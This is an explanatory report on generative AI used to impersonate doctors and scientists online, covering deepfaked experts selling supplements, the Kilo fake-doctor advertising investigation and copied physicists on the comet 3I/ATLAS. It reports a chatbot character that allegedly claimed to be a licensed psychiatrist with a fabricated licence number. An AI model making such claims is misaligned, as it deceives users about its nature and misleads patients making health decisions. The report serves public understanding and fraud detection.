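# AI Impersonation of Scientists, Doctors and Other Experts Online

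## What counts as impersonating an expert

A Facebook advertisement led diabetes patients in Australia to a video in which Jonathan Shaw, a professor of endocrinology, appeared to tell a journalist that metformin, the standard drug for type 2 diabetes, was "not enough to manage diabetes effectively" and that doctors who still prescribed it were "idiots". InSight+, an Australian medical news site, reported that the video was an AI fake that promoted a product the country's medicines regulator had not approved.

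AI impersonation of experts is the use of generative AI to make people falsely believe that a doctor, scientist, official or other specialist is giving or endorsing a message. The specialist may be a real person, like Shaw, or may exist only as a generated face with a job title. Sometimes the software itself is the impostor, as when a chatbot tells a user that it holds a medical licence. Much of the research concerns medicine, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field, but the same terms apply to the impersonation of a climate scientist or a central banker.

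### The technology and its honest uses

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Large language models, the kind that write text, predict likely words, and nothing in that process checks whether a statement is true. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, calls the output "expert-styled", meaning that it has a specialist's fluency and vocabulary whether or not the content is right.

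A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, which software builds from recordings of that voice. The two are often used together because a fake video of someone speaking needs a matching voice, but a clone can also be used alone, such as in a phone call. Nan points out that a language model can also write the script, so one person can produce both the fake doctor and the medical argument.

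None of this is deceptive by itself. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues that compared ordinary patient education with versions in a cloned physician's voice and in the patient's own cloned voice. A pilot study, *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, also treats synthetic doctors as a teaching aid.

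Consent and honest presentation separate such uses from impersonation, and the American Medical Association (AMA) has included both in a proposed rule. The rule would prohibit AI-generated or materially altered content that uses a physician's identity without informed consent, gives the false impression that the physician endorsed it, wrote it or exercised medical judgment in it, and would probably mislead a reasonable patient making a health decision. Under this wording, a missing disclosure label counts toward a finding of deception but is not decisive. The rule would be too narrow to define the whole problem because it covers only the misuse of a real physician's identity, which leaves out doctors invented by software.

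### Four forms of impersonation

A copied expert is a real, named specialist whose face, voice or name someone uses without consent, as in the Shaw video. The copy may speak on subjects outside the specialist's field. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a deepfake of David Taylor-Robinson, a child health specialist, giving advice on the menopause.

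Some fake experts are invented and not modelled on a real person. ESET's *Deepfake 'doctors' take to TikTok to peddle bogus cures* describes talking avatars, often in a corner of the screen, that recommend "natural" remedies with an air of authority. One praised an extract as superior to Ozempic, a drug known for weight loss, and sent viewers to an Amazon page for "relaxation drops". ESET, a security company, calls these avatars deepfakes. This looser usage is common, but it hides a practical difference. Shaw could say in public that the video was false, but when an avatar is modelled on nobody, no one has a personal reason to look for it or complain. Baydili and colleagues also distinguish copying a clinician, which "appropriates existing professional authority", from inventing one, which "constructs an artificial source of expertise". They call the apparent credibility that results in either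 case "synthetic authority". An invented expert does not need a face, and their review also describes work in which Menz and colleagues prompted AI tools to write testimonials from clinicians who did not exist.

An impersonator can also use an expert's name or credential without copying their face. A credential is a qualification, licence or post that anyone can check with the body that granted it. *Artificial intelligence-generated deepfakes in healthcare and biomedical research* (2025) reports that fraudsters now attribute written social media material, as well as fake video and audio, to researchers without their knowledge. An article under a real cardiologist's name would count, as would an account that quotes a real doctor's licence number. AI supplies the text, which has to sound as though a doctor wrote it. This form gets less attention than video, perhaps because it is less visually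 striking.

In the remaining form, an AI product presents itself as the professional, without a human impostor. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, a news article of June 2026, discusses two examples. According to a lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026, "Emilie", a character on the chatbot platform Character.AI, described itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fabricated state licence number. Doctronic is a prescription-renewal system whose makers market it as an AI doctor while stating that it has no licence and does not practise medicine. Athni distinguishes explicit impersonation, such as Emilie's alleged false claim to be licensed, from "title appropriation", such as Doctronic's use of the word "doctor". Doctronic's users can read that they are dealing with software, but the complaint is that its makers gain trust by using the word "doctor"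 and then disclaim it in the small print. It is debatable whether title appropriation is impersonation, but it is included here because a patient could reasonably take the title to mean that someone with a licence had vetted the advice.

Athni (2026) classifies these deepfakes differently in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*. Campbell (2026), in *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor*, summarises that classification as a list of uses: product endorsement, disinformation, engagement farming and phishing. Engagement farming means posting whatever attracts views and followers, which the account's owner can later turn into money. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or payment details. Campbell also suggests that a competitor might use a deepfake to damage a physician's reputation.

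Impersonations can be sorted by use or by form, and the same form can serve different uses. A copied cardiologist can sell capsules one week and gather followers the next, and an invented one can do both. Sorting by use helps an investigator find out where the money comes from or which law the operator broke. Sorting by form is better for judging remedies, because an identity check catches some forms and misses others, whatever their purpose. Neither list shows how common each kind is. Baydili and colleagues make the same point about Athni's article, which they say documents the phenomenon but is no guide to its prevalence.

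### Why expertise is worth stealing

Someone with diabetes who hears that metformin is inadequate has no practical way to test the claim. The relevant trials are long and technical, and the patient's own blood sugar on a given morning proves very little. So the patient asks whether the speaker ought to know, which looks like an easier question. More than a century of work in medicine has made that a sensible question. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) describes how education, licensing and professional accountability together give the public a reason to rely on a doctor's word without repeating the doctor's training.

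An impostor benefits from that system without going through any of it. According to Gavi's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing*, accounts that resemble real clinicians use the look and language of medicine but give viewers no reliable way to check who made the content, what qualifications that person has or whether evidence supports the advice.

Malkoç argues that people expect politicians and advertisers to bend the truth and listen to them with some suspicion, whereas people looking for health information are often more receptive to a claim that seems to carry medical authority. Malkoç cites research that finds older adults and people with depression, distress or loneliness are more receptive, and other research that finds large differences between cultures in how much the public defers to doctors.

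Malkoç calls the effect of copying an expert "embodied authority transfer". On this account, a recognised doctor's authority attaches to a body as well as to a certificate. Viewers respond to a familiar face, voice, posture and gaze before they weigh the words, and a deepfake attaches that response to a claim the doctor never made. This would explain why a deepfake of a child health researcher can sell menopause supplements, because viewers trust the professor in general and few consider the professor's field. The transfer is one layer of a larger scheme. Before it, fluent clinical language and invented citations lower the audience's resistance, and after it, many fake websites, patients and reviews appear to confirm the claim.

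Malkoç presents all this as an untested proposal, and the evidence for the transfer is indirect. In one of the supporting studies, by Liu and colleagues, people gave higher trust ratings to AI doctor avatars that looked older. Malkoç thinks this suggests that the makers of deepfakes deliberately exploit such biases, but an experiment on viewers cannot show what makers intend. Generic avatars are also more like invented experts than copied ones, so the result is little evidence of whether a deepfake can borrow a particular person's standing.

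The proposal can be tested by giving people the same false claim as plain text, from an anonymous avatar and from a deepfake of a clinician they recognise. Malkoç predicts that belief and compliance will rise at each step, with the largest rise at the last. If the anonymous avatar worked as well as the deepfake, looking like a doctor would be enough, and copying a real one would add little.

Campbell argues in a commentary, without data, that many supplement buyers already distrust mainstream medicine and want a doctor who agrees with them, so they don't investigate a message that suits their beliefs. The Shaw video fits this account rather well, because the fake professor recommended a product and also insulted the colleagues who prescribe the usual drug. Deference to doctors and wishful thinking can both influence the same viewer, and in either case the seller needs someone who looks like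 a doctor.

### Three questions about any expert message

To decide whether to rely on an expert's message, a viewer needs to know who is speaking, what qualification they hold, and whether they really said it. In an ordinary consultation, the patient knows all three because they are sitting in a registered doctor's surgery and hear the words directly. Online, some of these can be true while others are false, and each form of impersonation falsifies a different combination.

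| Form | Who is speaking? | What qualification do they hold? | Did they really say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied expert | False: someone else made the message | True of the person shown | False |
| Invented expert | False: the person does not exist | False | Nobody exists who could have said it |
| Stolen name or credential | False | Real, but it belongs to someone else | False where the text carries the expert's name |
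| AI product posing as a professional | False if it claims to be human | False if it claims a licence | True: the product did produce the words |

Checking an expert's qualifications can backfire when the impersonator has copied a real person. A suspicious patient who looked up Shaw would find a genuine endocrinologist and might well be more convinced. The check works much better against Emilie, whose alleged licence number was fabricated. But even a perfect recording of the conversation with Emilie would not reveal the impersonation, because the chatbot really did write what the user read.

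None of the three answers settles whether the medical claim is true. Baydili and colleagues insist on checking the claim and its source separately. A video with a faked doctor can still contain true statements, but even accurate advice misleads if it comes with an endorsement that no expert gave. A real, licensed physician can also say something false on camera without any impersonation taking place.

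### Before 2025

False medical endorsement is far older than AI. Sellers could always invent an expert cheaply by putting an actor in a white coat, or steal a real doctor's name by printing it without permission. A convincing endorsement on film was harder to get. Campbell recalls that supplement spokespeople usually had a degree, and that fame depended on television or powerful friends. According to *Artificial intelligence-generated deepfakes in healthcare and biomedical research*, AI made it faster and cheaper to attribute words to people without their consent.

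Deepfakes became widely known in 2017, but for some time they were not used against medicine. *Strategies to counter disinformation for healthcare practitioners and policymakers*, a guide from that period, noted that a convincing fake video still required professional effects designers and actors. It reported that nobody had yet used a deepfake against the medical community, but advised health workers to prepare.

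By October 2023 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was fact-checking AI-generated doctors on social media. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Doctors Spread Harmful Medical Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, collects the coverage. Its machine-written summary mentions a claim that chia seeds cure diabetes and puts the audience in the millions. Malkoç cites the security company Bitdefender, which counted more than 1,000 deepfake health videos for over 40 supplement products on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024.

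In July 2024 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, on scam videos that copied real doctors. According to SciTechDaily's account of the report, people may be suspicious of a stranger who praises a treatment, but not of a doctor they recognize. Many of the videos appeared on Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, told the journal that it would investigate the examples and that it did not allow content intended to deceive or defraud.

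## How fake experts are produced and paid for

The makers of such videos want viewers to buy something. In *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches*, the British consumer organisation Which? followed one set of adverts to a website that sold the patches. The site had only just been created, and Which? treats that as a warning sign because scammers often register new websites for their schemes.

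An operator turns a doctor's old television interview into an advert for those patches in the stages below. The operator skips the voice and video for adverts that need only a photograph and a few lines of text.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Public footage of a real doctor, or a written description of an imaginary one | A face to show the viewer | The image software company, if the face is generated; almost nobody, if the footage is public |
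| Script | The product and its intended buyers | A sales talk in medical language | The language model company |
| Voice | The script and, for a clone, recordings of the doctor | A soundtrack | The speech software company |
| Video | The face and the soundtrack | A clip of the doctor speaking the script | The video software company |
| Account | A name, a picture and contact details | A page that can post or advertise | The platform |
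| Reach | The clip, plus an advertising budget or a place in recommendations | Viewers, some of whom click | The platform |
| Sale | Visitors to a product page | A payment, a subscription or a commission | The marketplace, web host, payment company or regulator |

### From a face to a finished clip

People who impersonate a real expert work from public footage. A doctor who often appears on television has hours of clear video and audio online, which nobody can withdraw. Others invent an expert by writing a description, perhaps of a grey-haired cardiologist in a white coat, from which image software generates a face that belongs to no one.

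Scriptwriting is the hardest stage to police. A language model company can refuse requests for false medical endorsements, but a request for friendly advice about weight gain after the menopause looks much like ordinary marketing. The deception often starts only when the operator attributes the words to a doctor.

Speech software clones a doctor's voice by reducing recordings of it to a set of numbers that capture features such as pitch, tone and accent. It then uses those numbers to generate new speech from a script. A company that offers cloning could ask for proof that the speaker agreed, but this wouldn't prevent the use of invented experts, because they can have any synthetic voice and don't need to sound like a real person.

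In the original footage, the doctor's mouth forms different words. Lip-sync software works out which mouth shapes fit the new soundtrack, then redraws the lower face frame by frame. The studio, clothes and hand gestures can stay the same, which helps explain why a copied interview looks like a real broadcast. If the source is a single photograph, the software also has to generate blinks and head movements. Which? lists poor lip movements, robotic voices and blurry details among the signs of a fake, but warns that better technology is making fakes harder to spot.

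BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos* quotes Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, who says that accessible tools for voice cloning and avatars have "transformed the fraud and impersonation landscape". AI can also make branding cheaper. In The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a supplement seller named Silvestrini says that using AI to design a logo, packaging and a website saved him tens of thousands of dollars and months of work compared with his first venture, a wellness drink. That is his own estimate, and he still had to hire a Californian laboratory to help make the product. But a fraudster who doesn't care what is in the bottle can make the same saving. Packaging and a polished website, once modest evidence that a company had money behind it, are now much weaker evidence.

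### An account and an audience

Clips make money only if people see them. One way to reach viewers is to post regularly and let the platform recommend the clips to users who seem likely to watch. This costs little, and although an audience can take time to build, it can become very large. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts that publish AI-made health content and promote supplements and guides. Together, the accounts had more than 81.5 million followers.

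The other way to reach people is to buy advertising. The operator sets a budget and describes the target audience, and the platform starts showing the advert after accepting it. Advertising doesn't require followers, so a page created this week can reach as many people as an old one.

Advertising also leaves records, because somebody has to pay the platform and Meta publishes figures on how often it has shown an advert in the EU, but no comparable figures for the United States or Canada. Journalists and regulators can therefore check afterwards how often a European campaign was shown, which they can rarely do with clips that spread through private recommendations.

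Taking down individual clips does little to stop a determined operator. BMJ Group quotes a doctor named Jones, who employs a social media specialist to find deepfakes that misrepresent his views and try to get them removed. Even when that works, he says, "they just pop up the next day under a different name". The operator still has the footage, the voice and the shop, and needs only a new account. A company with stock, a bank account and a payment provider should take longer to replace, so action against the seller should disrupt the operator more than removing a video does.

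### The sale and the commission

According to Which?, adverts of this kind typically lead to dubious products, items that do not exist or subscription traps, where the customer makes what looks like a small or single payment but the seller keeps charging the card.

Sellers can spend more on advertising when they sell subscriptions. In an invented example, an advert costs 1.5 cents per showing and one showing in 2,000 leads to a purchase, so the seller spends $30 on advertising for each buyer. Selling that buyer a single $20 bottle loses money, but a $20 monthly subscription brings in $60 if the buyer fails to cancel for three months. A clear price and an easy way to cancel would therefore hurt this business even if the fake doctor stayed online.

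The person who makes the fake often doesn't sell the product. Under affiliate marketing, the seller gives an outside promoter a personal link or code and pays a commission on each sale made through it. Silvestrini works with more than three dozen independent creators, who promote the supplement through what appear to be personal accounts.

404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* uses details from a lawsuit to describe how a group of YouTubers in their twenties built a large number of AI-generated influencers. They used them to sell a supplement brand called Rosabella, largely to older people, on TikTok's built-in marketplace. Mallory DeMille, who studies the supplements industry, told 404 Media that the people involved had a background in dropshipping, which means selling goods that a supplier stocks and ships. LiFO's *Το εργοστάσιο τεχνητής νοημοσύνης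 που πουλούσε συμπληρώματα στο TikTok Shop* (2026) describes the same kind of selling, with "doctors" in white coats who talk about food, inflammation and the liver.

404 Media notes that earlier spam of this type earned money from views, whereas these promoters earned it from sales. This probably affects what the avatars say, because holding viewers' attention is not enough to earn a commission. The promoters have to persuade someone to buy, and a doctor's recommendation is a direct way to do that.

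Affiliate marketing also lets everyone involved blame somebody else. The seller can say that it never made the video, the promoter may be anonymous, and the platform can say that its rules require advertisers to obey the law. The seller's defence has some merit. A seller with hundreds of promoters would struggle to watch every clip before it appears, and a promoter who exaggerates collects the commission while the seller receives the complaints. But the seller chose to pay by the sale, which requires it to record which promoter brought in which buyer. It could use those records to trace many of the sales that a fake doctor produced and withhold the commission.

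### The Kilo investigation

An advert on Meta's platforms, headlined "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits", promised weight loss and cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. It linked to an article on a site called Health Insider that quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist and named a fourth medical professional, Alexandra Pierce, as its author. They all recommended Beyond Body, a real diet app, but Silverman (2026) reports in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* that the doctors did not exist.

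Silverman writes for Indicator, a publication on digital investigations. It worked with six partners: 15min in Lithuania, Le Monde in France, NDR in Germany, Maldita.es in Spain, Facta in Italy and the film-makers Buried Signals. The seven newsrooms published their findings on 1 December 2026, after analysing more than 30,000 Meta adverts and hundreds of articles, obtaining company records, and interviewing customers and former employees. Their investigation led to Kilo grupė, a company in Vilnius that has launched or invested in diet programmes, mental health apps, supplements and devices.

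The journalists found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts. The network advertised through more than 90 Facebook pages featuring fake doctors, scientists and influencers, and backed the adverts with scores of fake customer reviews and Reddit posts. Eight in ten sampled adverts led to websites that looked like health news outlets, according to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*. A reader would therefore see one doctor in the advert and several more in the article, who seemed to have reached the same opinion independently.

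One of the most quoted fake experts was "Dr Elizabeth Hartman, MD, Endocrinologist". She appeared in more than 3,000 adverts in the sample, with at least 40 different pictures. Many of these were AI-generated, stock images or photographs that the journalists could not verify. An invented expert evidently doesn't need a consistent face, perhaps because few people see two of the adverts together. A platform that searched for repeated faces could easily have missed her, but a search for her name and job title would have found thousands of adverts.

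Companies in the network also used the names and likenesses of practising physicians without their permission. Checking whether the named doctor existed would have exposed Hartman, who was invented, but not these adverts.

Between June 2025 and June 2026, Meta showed the sampled adverts 443 million times in the EU. One person may account for dozens of those showings. The figure excludes the United States, which former employees called Kilo's main market.

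Indicator estimates that the sampled adverts cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, based on their reach, or 1.0 to 1.7 cents each time one was shown in the EU. At that rate, the "Cardiologist Warns" advert, which Meta showed more than 76,000 times in the EU in 2025, would have cost roughly $800 to $1,300. The total for all the adverts must have been higher than the estimate, because seven of the Facebook pages alone ran at least 135,669 adverts. A former marketing employee told the journalists that Facebook advertising for some products cost between €1.5 million and €2.5 million a month.

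Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025, over 70% more than in 2024, and spent €221.5 million on marketing, or about 55 cents of every euro it took in. Both figures cover the whole group, so they include sales and adverts that did not involve fake doctors. In its audited accounts, Kilo names "aggressive user acquisition strategies" as a key factor in its growth.

A stock photograph and a made-up name would have been enough for many of the adverts, and advertisers had access to both long before image generators. AI made it easier to supply a new face for each version of an advert. Kilo could have its adverts shown hundreds of millions of times because it had the money to pay for this and Meta accepted the adverts.

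Some health claims went well beyond weight loss. Adverts for Pulsetto, a device Kilo had invested in, claimed it could help treat symptoms of depression, and promotions for InnerFlo, a sound therapy app, said it could help treat alcoholism. Silverman reports that medical evidence supports neither claim. Customers in North America and Europe complained about misleading subscription charges and products that did not work.

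The World Medical Association, a federation of national physicians' associations, told the journalists that it was "deeply concerned" about both fake physicians and the misused identities of real ones. It said that AI tools now allow people to create both "at unprecedented scale" and called the investigation one more example in a growing list. The association was also concerned about selling "across borders." In this case, a Lithuanian group used invented doctors with English names to reach customers on two continents through an American platform.

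### Replies from Kilo and Meta

Kilo had announced changes eleven days before the investigation appeared. In a paid press release, ELTA's *„Kilo“ stabdo penkias programėles ir įveda taisykles dirbtinio intelekto kuriamai reklamai*, the group said it had stopped advertising five apps (Cardi Health, Joggo, MyBody, MyDiabetes and BB Fasting) and selling them to new users while it carried out an audit. Pulsetto's board had suspended the company's sales on 10 November. Kilo put the revenue lost through all these decisions at more than €2 million, about half a per cent of its revenue for 2025.

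The group said the audit began in October. Its chief executive, Žygimantas Surintas, acknowledged that media questions in November led Kilo to widen and speed up the audit, so the suspensions are weak evidence that the group's own controls were working.

Surintas also said that the group's companies had made their own marketing decisions with complete freedom. Kilo describes itself as their investor and strategic partner, and says it also provides them with administration, payment services and guidance. Handling the companies' payments gave Kilo more influence than an ordinary shareholder would have, though it doesn't mean that Kilo approved their adverts. Kilo says that it was involved in Pulsetto only at board level and repeatedly raised concerns about that company's marketing.

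The press release focuses on AI, warning that generative tools can produce convincing but inaccurate content, known as hallucinations. Hallucination is a poor explanation for an endocrinologist who appears in more than 3,000 adverts, though it might explain a doctor who appears once in a careless draft.

A more useful rule in Kilo's new marketing standard lets companies in the group and their marketing partners name a specialist in an advert only if they have a valid signed contract with that person. An invented doctor cannot sign a contract, and a real physician whose name a company uses without permission will not have signed one, so the rule covers both kinds of fake without any need to detect AI. It works only if Kilo enforces it, including against affiliates. Kilo says its companies are reviewing their affiliate contracts and have ended some.

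Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, declined to comment on the record but sent links to the company's rules and said that advertisers must comply with them and with the law. Platform law determines whether Meta itself had a duty to stop the adverts.

### First official steps in Lithuania

On the day of publication, Lithuania's Prosecutor General's Office instructed the Financial Crime Investigation Service to look into the journalists' findings. The next day, two Social Democratic members of parliament, Laurynas Šedvydis and Orinta Leiputė, wrote to the prosecutors, the consumer protection authority, the tax inspectorate and the competition council. *Dėl „Kilo grupės“ veiklos socialdemokratai kreipiasi į keturias institucijas* (Angeloska, 2026) reports that they asked the consumer authority to check whether the doctors and reviews were authentic and whether customers could cancel and get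 refunds. They asked the competition council whether deceptive marketing had given Kilo an unlawful advantage over its rivals.

The two politicians also wanted prosecutors and tax inspectors to examine a transfer of Kilo shares on 20 November, the day the group published its press release. They asked whether the deal made economic sense and whether it could affect the company's ability to meet its obligations. The timing justifies the question but does not show that anyone acted improperly.

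On 2 December, 15min reported that the consumer authority had said there might be signs of fraud (*Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“*). Tadas Burgaila, Kilo's founder and largest shareholder, conceded that some of the companies had "exceeded the speed limit" (15min, *Prabilo Tadas Burgaila*). On 7 December he withdrew from the group's management and apologised to consumers and doctors (Juozapaitis, *Tadas Burgaila traukiasi iš „Kilo grupės“ valdymo, atsiprašė vartotojų ir gydytojų*).

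The Financial Crime Investigation Service announced a pre-trial investigation on 8 December. BNS's *Teisėsauga pradėjo ikiteisminį tyrimą dėl „Kilo grupės“* (2026) reports that the investigation covers suspected fraud, which carries up to eight years in prison, and suspected credit fraud, which means obtaining loans, subsidies or similar support by deception. Kilo's leaders say that they did not know about the widespread harmful practices and that nobody cleared the marketing with them. Investigators have not yet established whether anyone committed either offence.

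## Real doctors and scientists copied with AI

When a real expert is copied, a colleague, patient or relative sometimes finds the fake first. David Taylor-Robinson, the child health specialist whose deepfake gave advice on the menopause, did not use TikTok. On 11 August 2025 a colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed him to ask, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?"

### Taylor-Robinson, Selbie and Wellness Nest

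According to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025), the videos' creators altered genuine footage of Taylor-Robinson talking about the health divide between the north and south of England at a conference of Public Health England, then the government's public health agency. In the altered version, he appears to describe "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out of the bed. Other videos reused footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee in May 2025.

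The fake professor then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company, and praised its "science-backed" plant extracts. He said that "women I work with" often reported deeper sleep and fewer hot flushes. The real Taylor-Robinson is not a menopause expert, and the script invented these patients. A link in the account's profile led to the company's shop.

The same account, @better_healthy_life, posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England. The footage seems to come from a talk at the same conference, which suggests the operator found both men in one set of recordings. Selbie doesn't use social media and learned of the videos from Full Fact. He called them "an amazing imitation" and their content "total nonsense". A cruder fake showed Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, discussing the menopause in a mixture of American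 and British accents. The operator apparently wanted people who looked authoritative, whether or not they knew any medicine.

The thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 459 comments by the time TikTok banned the account. One commenter wrote "Exactly what I'm going through", and another thought the products sounded good but expensive. The comments suggest some viewers took the advice seriously, but nobody outside the business knows how many bought anything.

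When the university reported these videos, TikTok found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but it only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's message, and blamed the delay on a moderation error.

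It is less clear who made money. Wellness Nest pays affiliates for sales, and Full Fact found links with what looked like referral codes on some accounts posting deepfakes, but could not confirm that the codes belonged to the company's affiliate programme. After a French newspaper's report on similar fakes in July 2025, the company said that it had never used AI-generated content, that some affiliates' promotions went too far, and that its small team could not monitor affiliates around the world. It later said that the accounts Full Fact found were "100% unaffiliated" with it. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the earlier one leaves open the possibility that affiliates made the fakes. Wellness Nest did not say whether the links had generated sales or whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes.

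Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes. It linked to guides on choosing people to impersonate, cloning their voices and evading the platforms' detection systems. The company did not reply to a question about the blog. Because such instructions are circulating, dozens of similar videos could be the work of many unconnected people.

The fakes that linked to Wellness Nest also appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Some seemed to show Michael Mosley, a British television doctor who died in 2024. An AFP report carried by NDTV that year had already described deepfakes of Mosley and other famous doctors selling untested syrups for diabetes. Taylor-Robinson is much less famous, and few TikTok users can have known his face. A plausible professor speaking at a real conference may have been enough to make his video succeed, probably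 without the trust that viewers place in a familiar doctor.

Health podcasts are another obvious source of footage, since a guest sits still, faces a camera and talks for an hour. EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'* (European Broadcasting Union, April 2025) reports that someone turned a 2023 podcast, in which the British surgeon Karan Rajan discussed endometriosis, into a paid TikTok advert for moringa leaf capsules, supposedly a remedy for high cortisol. Rajan, who has 5.3 million TikTok followers, asked the account behind the advert, Healthy Life UK, to stop using his likeness, and it blocked him. The account later disappeared from TikTok.

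TikTok could have rejected that advert without examining Rajan's face. The fake surgeon in it blamed Britain's poor health mainly on a shortage of vitamins, and British advertising rules forbid any suggestion that vitamin deficiency is widespread.

### Copies with nothing to sell

Many copied doctors appear in videos that don't advertise anything, so investigators have no shop link to lead them to a company they can question. In early 2026, the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback searched TikTok for AI doctors. *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* describes how the researchers typed "doctor advice" into the app's search box, opened the accounts that came up and followed TikTok's suggestions to similar ones. They found 18 accounts in a few hours. Detection software generally rated the speech in the videos as probably AI-generated.

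One TikTok account, @wellnesstips66, copied Paul Zalzal, an orthopaedic surgeon who co-hosts the podcast *Talking With Docs*. The fake Zalzal wore a cap with the podcast's logo. The researchers searched for the account's name and profile picture and found matching accounts on Facebook and YouTube that also copied him. Other TikTok accounts copied his co-host, the surgeon Brad Weening, and Garth Davis, a weight-loss doctor.

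Their false advice was fairly ordinary. The fake Weening said that turmeric reduces high blood sugar. Some studies suggest that a compound in turmeric could help, but it cannot replace diabetes medication. The fake Davis presented poor sleep and intense cravings as signs of too much sugar in the body, although many conditions cause both. A patient could hear either claim from a well-meaning friend, so the content alone would not reveal that the doctors were fake.

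Most of the 18 accounts had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos on one of them drew more than 14 million views. Science Feedback could identify only some of the people shown. The others may be copies of less familiar doctors or may not exist, so these figures may not reflect the reach of copied experts alone.

The operators could have earned money from the audience itself. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for popular videos longer than a minute if the account has at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Several accounts had far more than 10,000 followers, and the videos Science Feedback analysed were longer than a minute. An operator can also sell a large account to someone who wants a ready-made audience for a scam. Science Feedback thinks such future income is the likely motive, though it did not trace any payments.

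The hosts of *Talking With Docs* warned their followers about the fakes in January 2026. TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule after Science Feedback sent it the list. Most of these accounts had also failed to label their AI-generated content, as TikTok requires. TikTok could presumably have found them itself, since outsiders did so in an afternoon using its search.

### Physicists and the comet 3I/ATLAS

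In the autumn of 2025, people made money, or tried to, from an audience interested in aliens. Astronomers had discovered 3I/ATLAS on 1 July, the third object seen passing through the solar system from elsewhere in the galaxy. Rumours soon spread that it was a spacecraft, but NASA says it is a comet and poses no danger. Three astronomers said in *Scientists Did NOT Agree That 3I/ATLAS Is Alien Spacecraft Approaching Earth* (Malashenko, 2025) that scientists overwhelmingly share this view.

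Deepfakes soon made famous physicists appear to disagree. IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?* describes videos in which Michio Kaku, an American theoretical physicist and popular author, appeared to say that the object came from another galaxy and that NASA had "classified its true origin". On 28 October Kaku complained on X about "crazy false claims" in his name and asked YouTube and TikTok to respond faster to removal requests. TikTok said it was removing the videos, and YouTube reportedly took down several.

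Kaku really had discussed 3I/ATLAS on television. *Kaku on Mystery Space Object*, a post on his official website, promotes his interview with Newsmax, an American news channel. Anyone who searched for his name and the comet could therefore find a genuine interview, which would make a fake one more believable.

Brian Cox, a particle physicist at the University of Manchester who presents science documentaries, had the same problem. He wrote that YouTube was "bloody slow" to act. VUBot's repost of IGN's *Physicist Brian Cox Thanks YouTube for Taking Down 'AI Shite' Accounts* reports that he later thanked the company for removing "the more prominent" accounts, which implies that smaller ones remained. Cox also said that if he appears to agree with people who believe in flying saucers or a flat Earth, the video is fake, a rule of thumb that works well for viewers who already know his opinions.

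Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, has argued that 3I/ATLAS could be alien technology, while accepting that it may well be natural. A YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" copied his face and voice but left out that caveat, in videos with titles such as "3I/ATLAS Is a PROBE — New Data Leaves No Doubt". Because the videos exaggerated Loeb's position rather than reversing it, as the Cox fakes did, someone who had read about his theory had less reason to be suspicious. One visible clue was a stopped clock in the background.

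Tangermann, in *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube*, reports that the fake Loeb channel had more than 1.4 million views and could have earned between $14,000 and $42,000. That estimate assumes one to three cents per view and that YouTube was paying the channel, which nobody has confirmed. The total also includes views from before the channel switched to Loeb on 24 November. When it opened in September, it showed a man in a lab coat, "Dr. Ricardo Reyes", who recommended natural diabetes treatments in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines.

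Other channels have changed subject just as abruptly. The Taiwan FactCheck Center and a government cybersecurity institute studied 74 YouTube channels that published videos of AI-generated doctors. Wei-Ting Chen reports in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* that 15 of them dropped health overnight and began posting about government subsidies, financial crises and wars. The operators seem to have chosen topics that drew viewers and used whichever expert suited them, whether a doctor or an astronomer.

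Loeb said he and his fans filed dozens of reports with YouTube. YouTube removed the channel after he emailed the company directly, according to Primetimer's *YouTube removes AI-generated 3I/ATLAS videos impersonating Harvard professor Avi Loeb*. Fryer (2025), in *3I/ATLAS Deep Fake Videos*, dates Loeb's announcement of the removal to 8 December, two weeks after the impersonation began. IBTimes UK's *YouTube Takes Down AI-Generated 3I/ATLAS Channel To Fight Misinformation* calls YouTube's response quick, which is fair only if the response time is measured from Loeb's email rather than from the earlier reports.

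Unlike supplement fraud, these cases do not depend on selling viewers a product. The operator of the fake Loeb videos could earn money from advertisements shown beside them, which leaves outsiders with little to investigate. Full Fact could follow a link to Wellness Nest and ask questions, but only YouTube would know whom it had paid for the Loeb videos, if it paid anyone.

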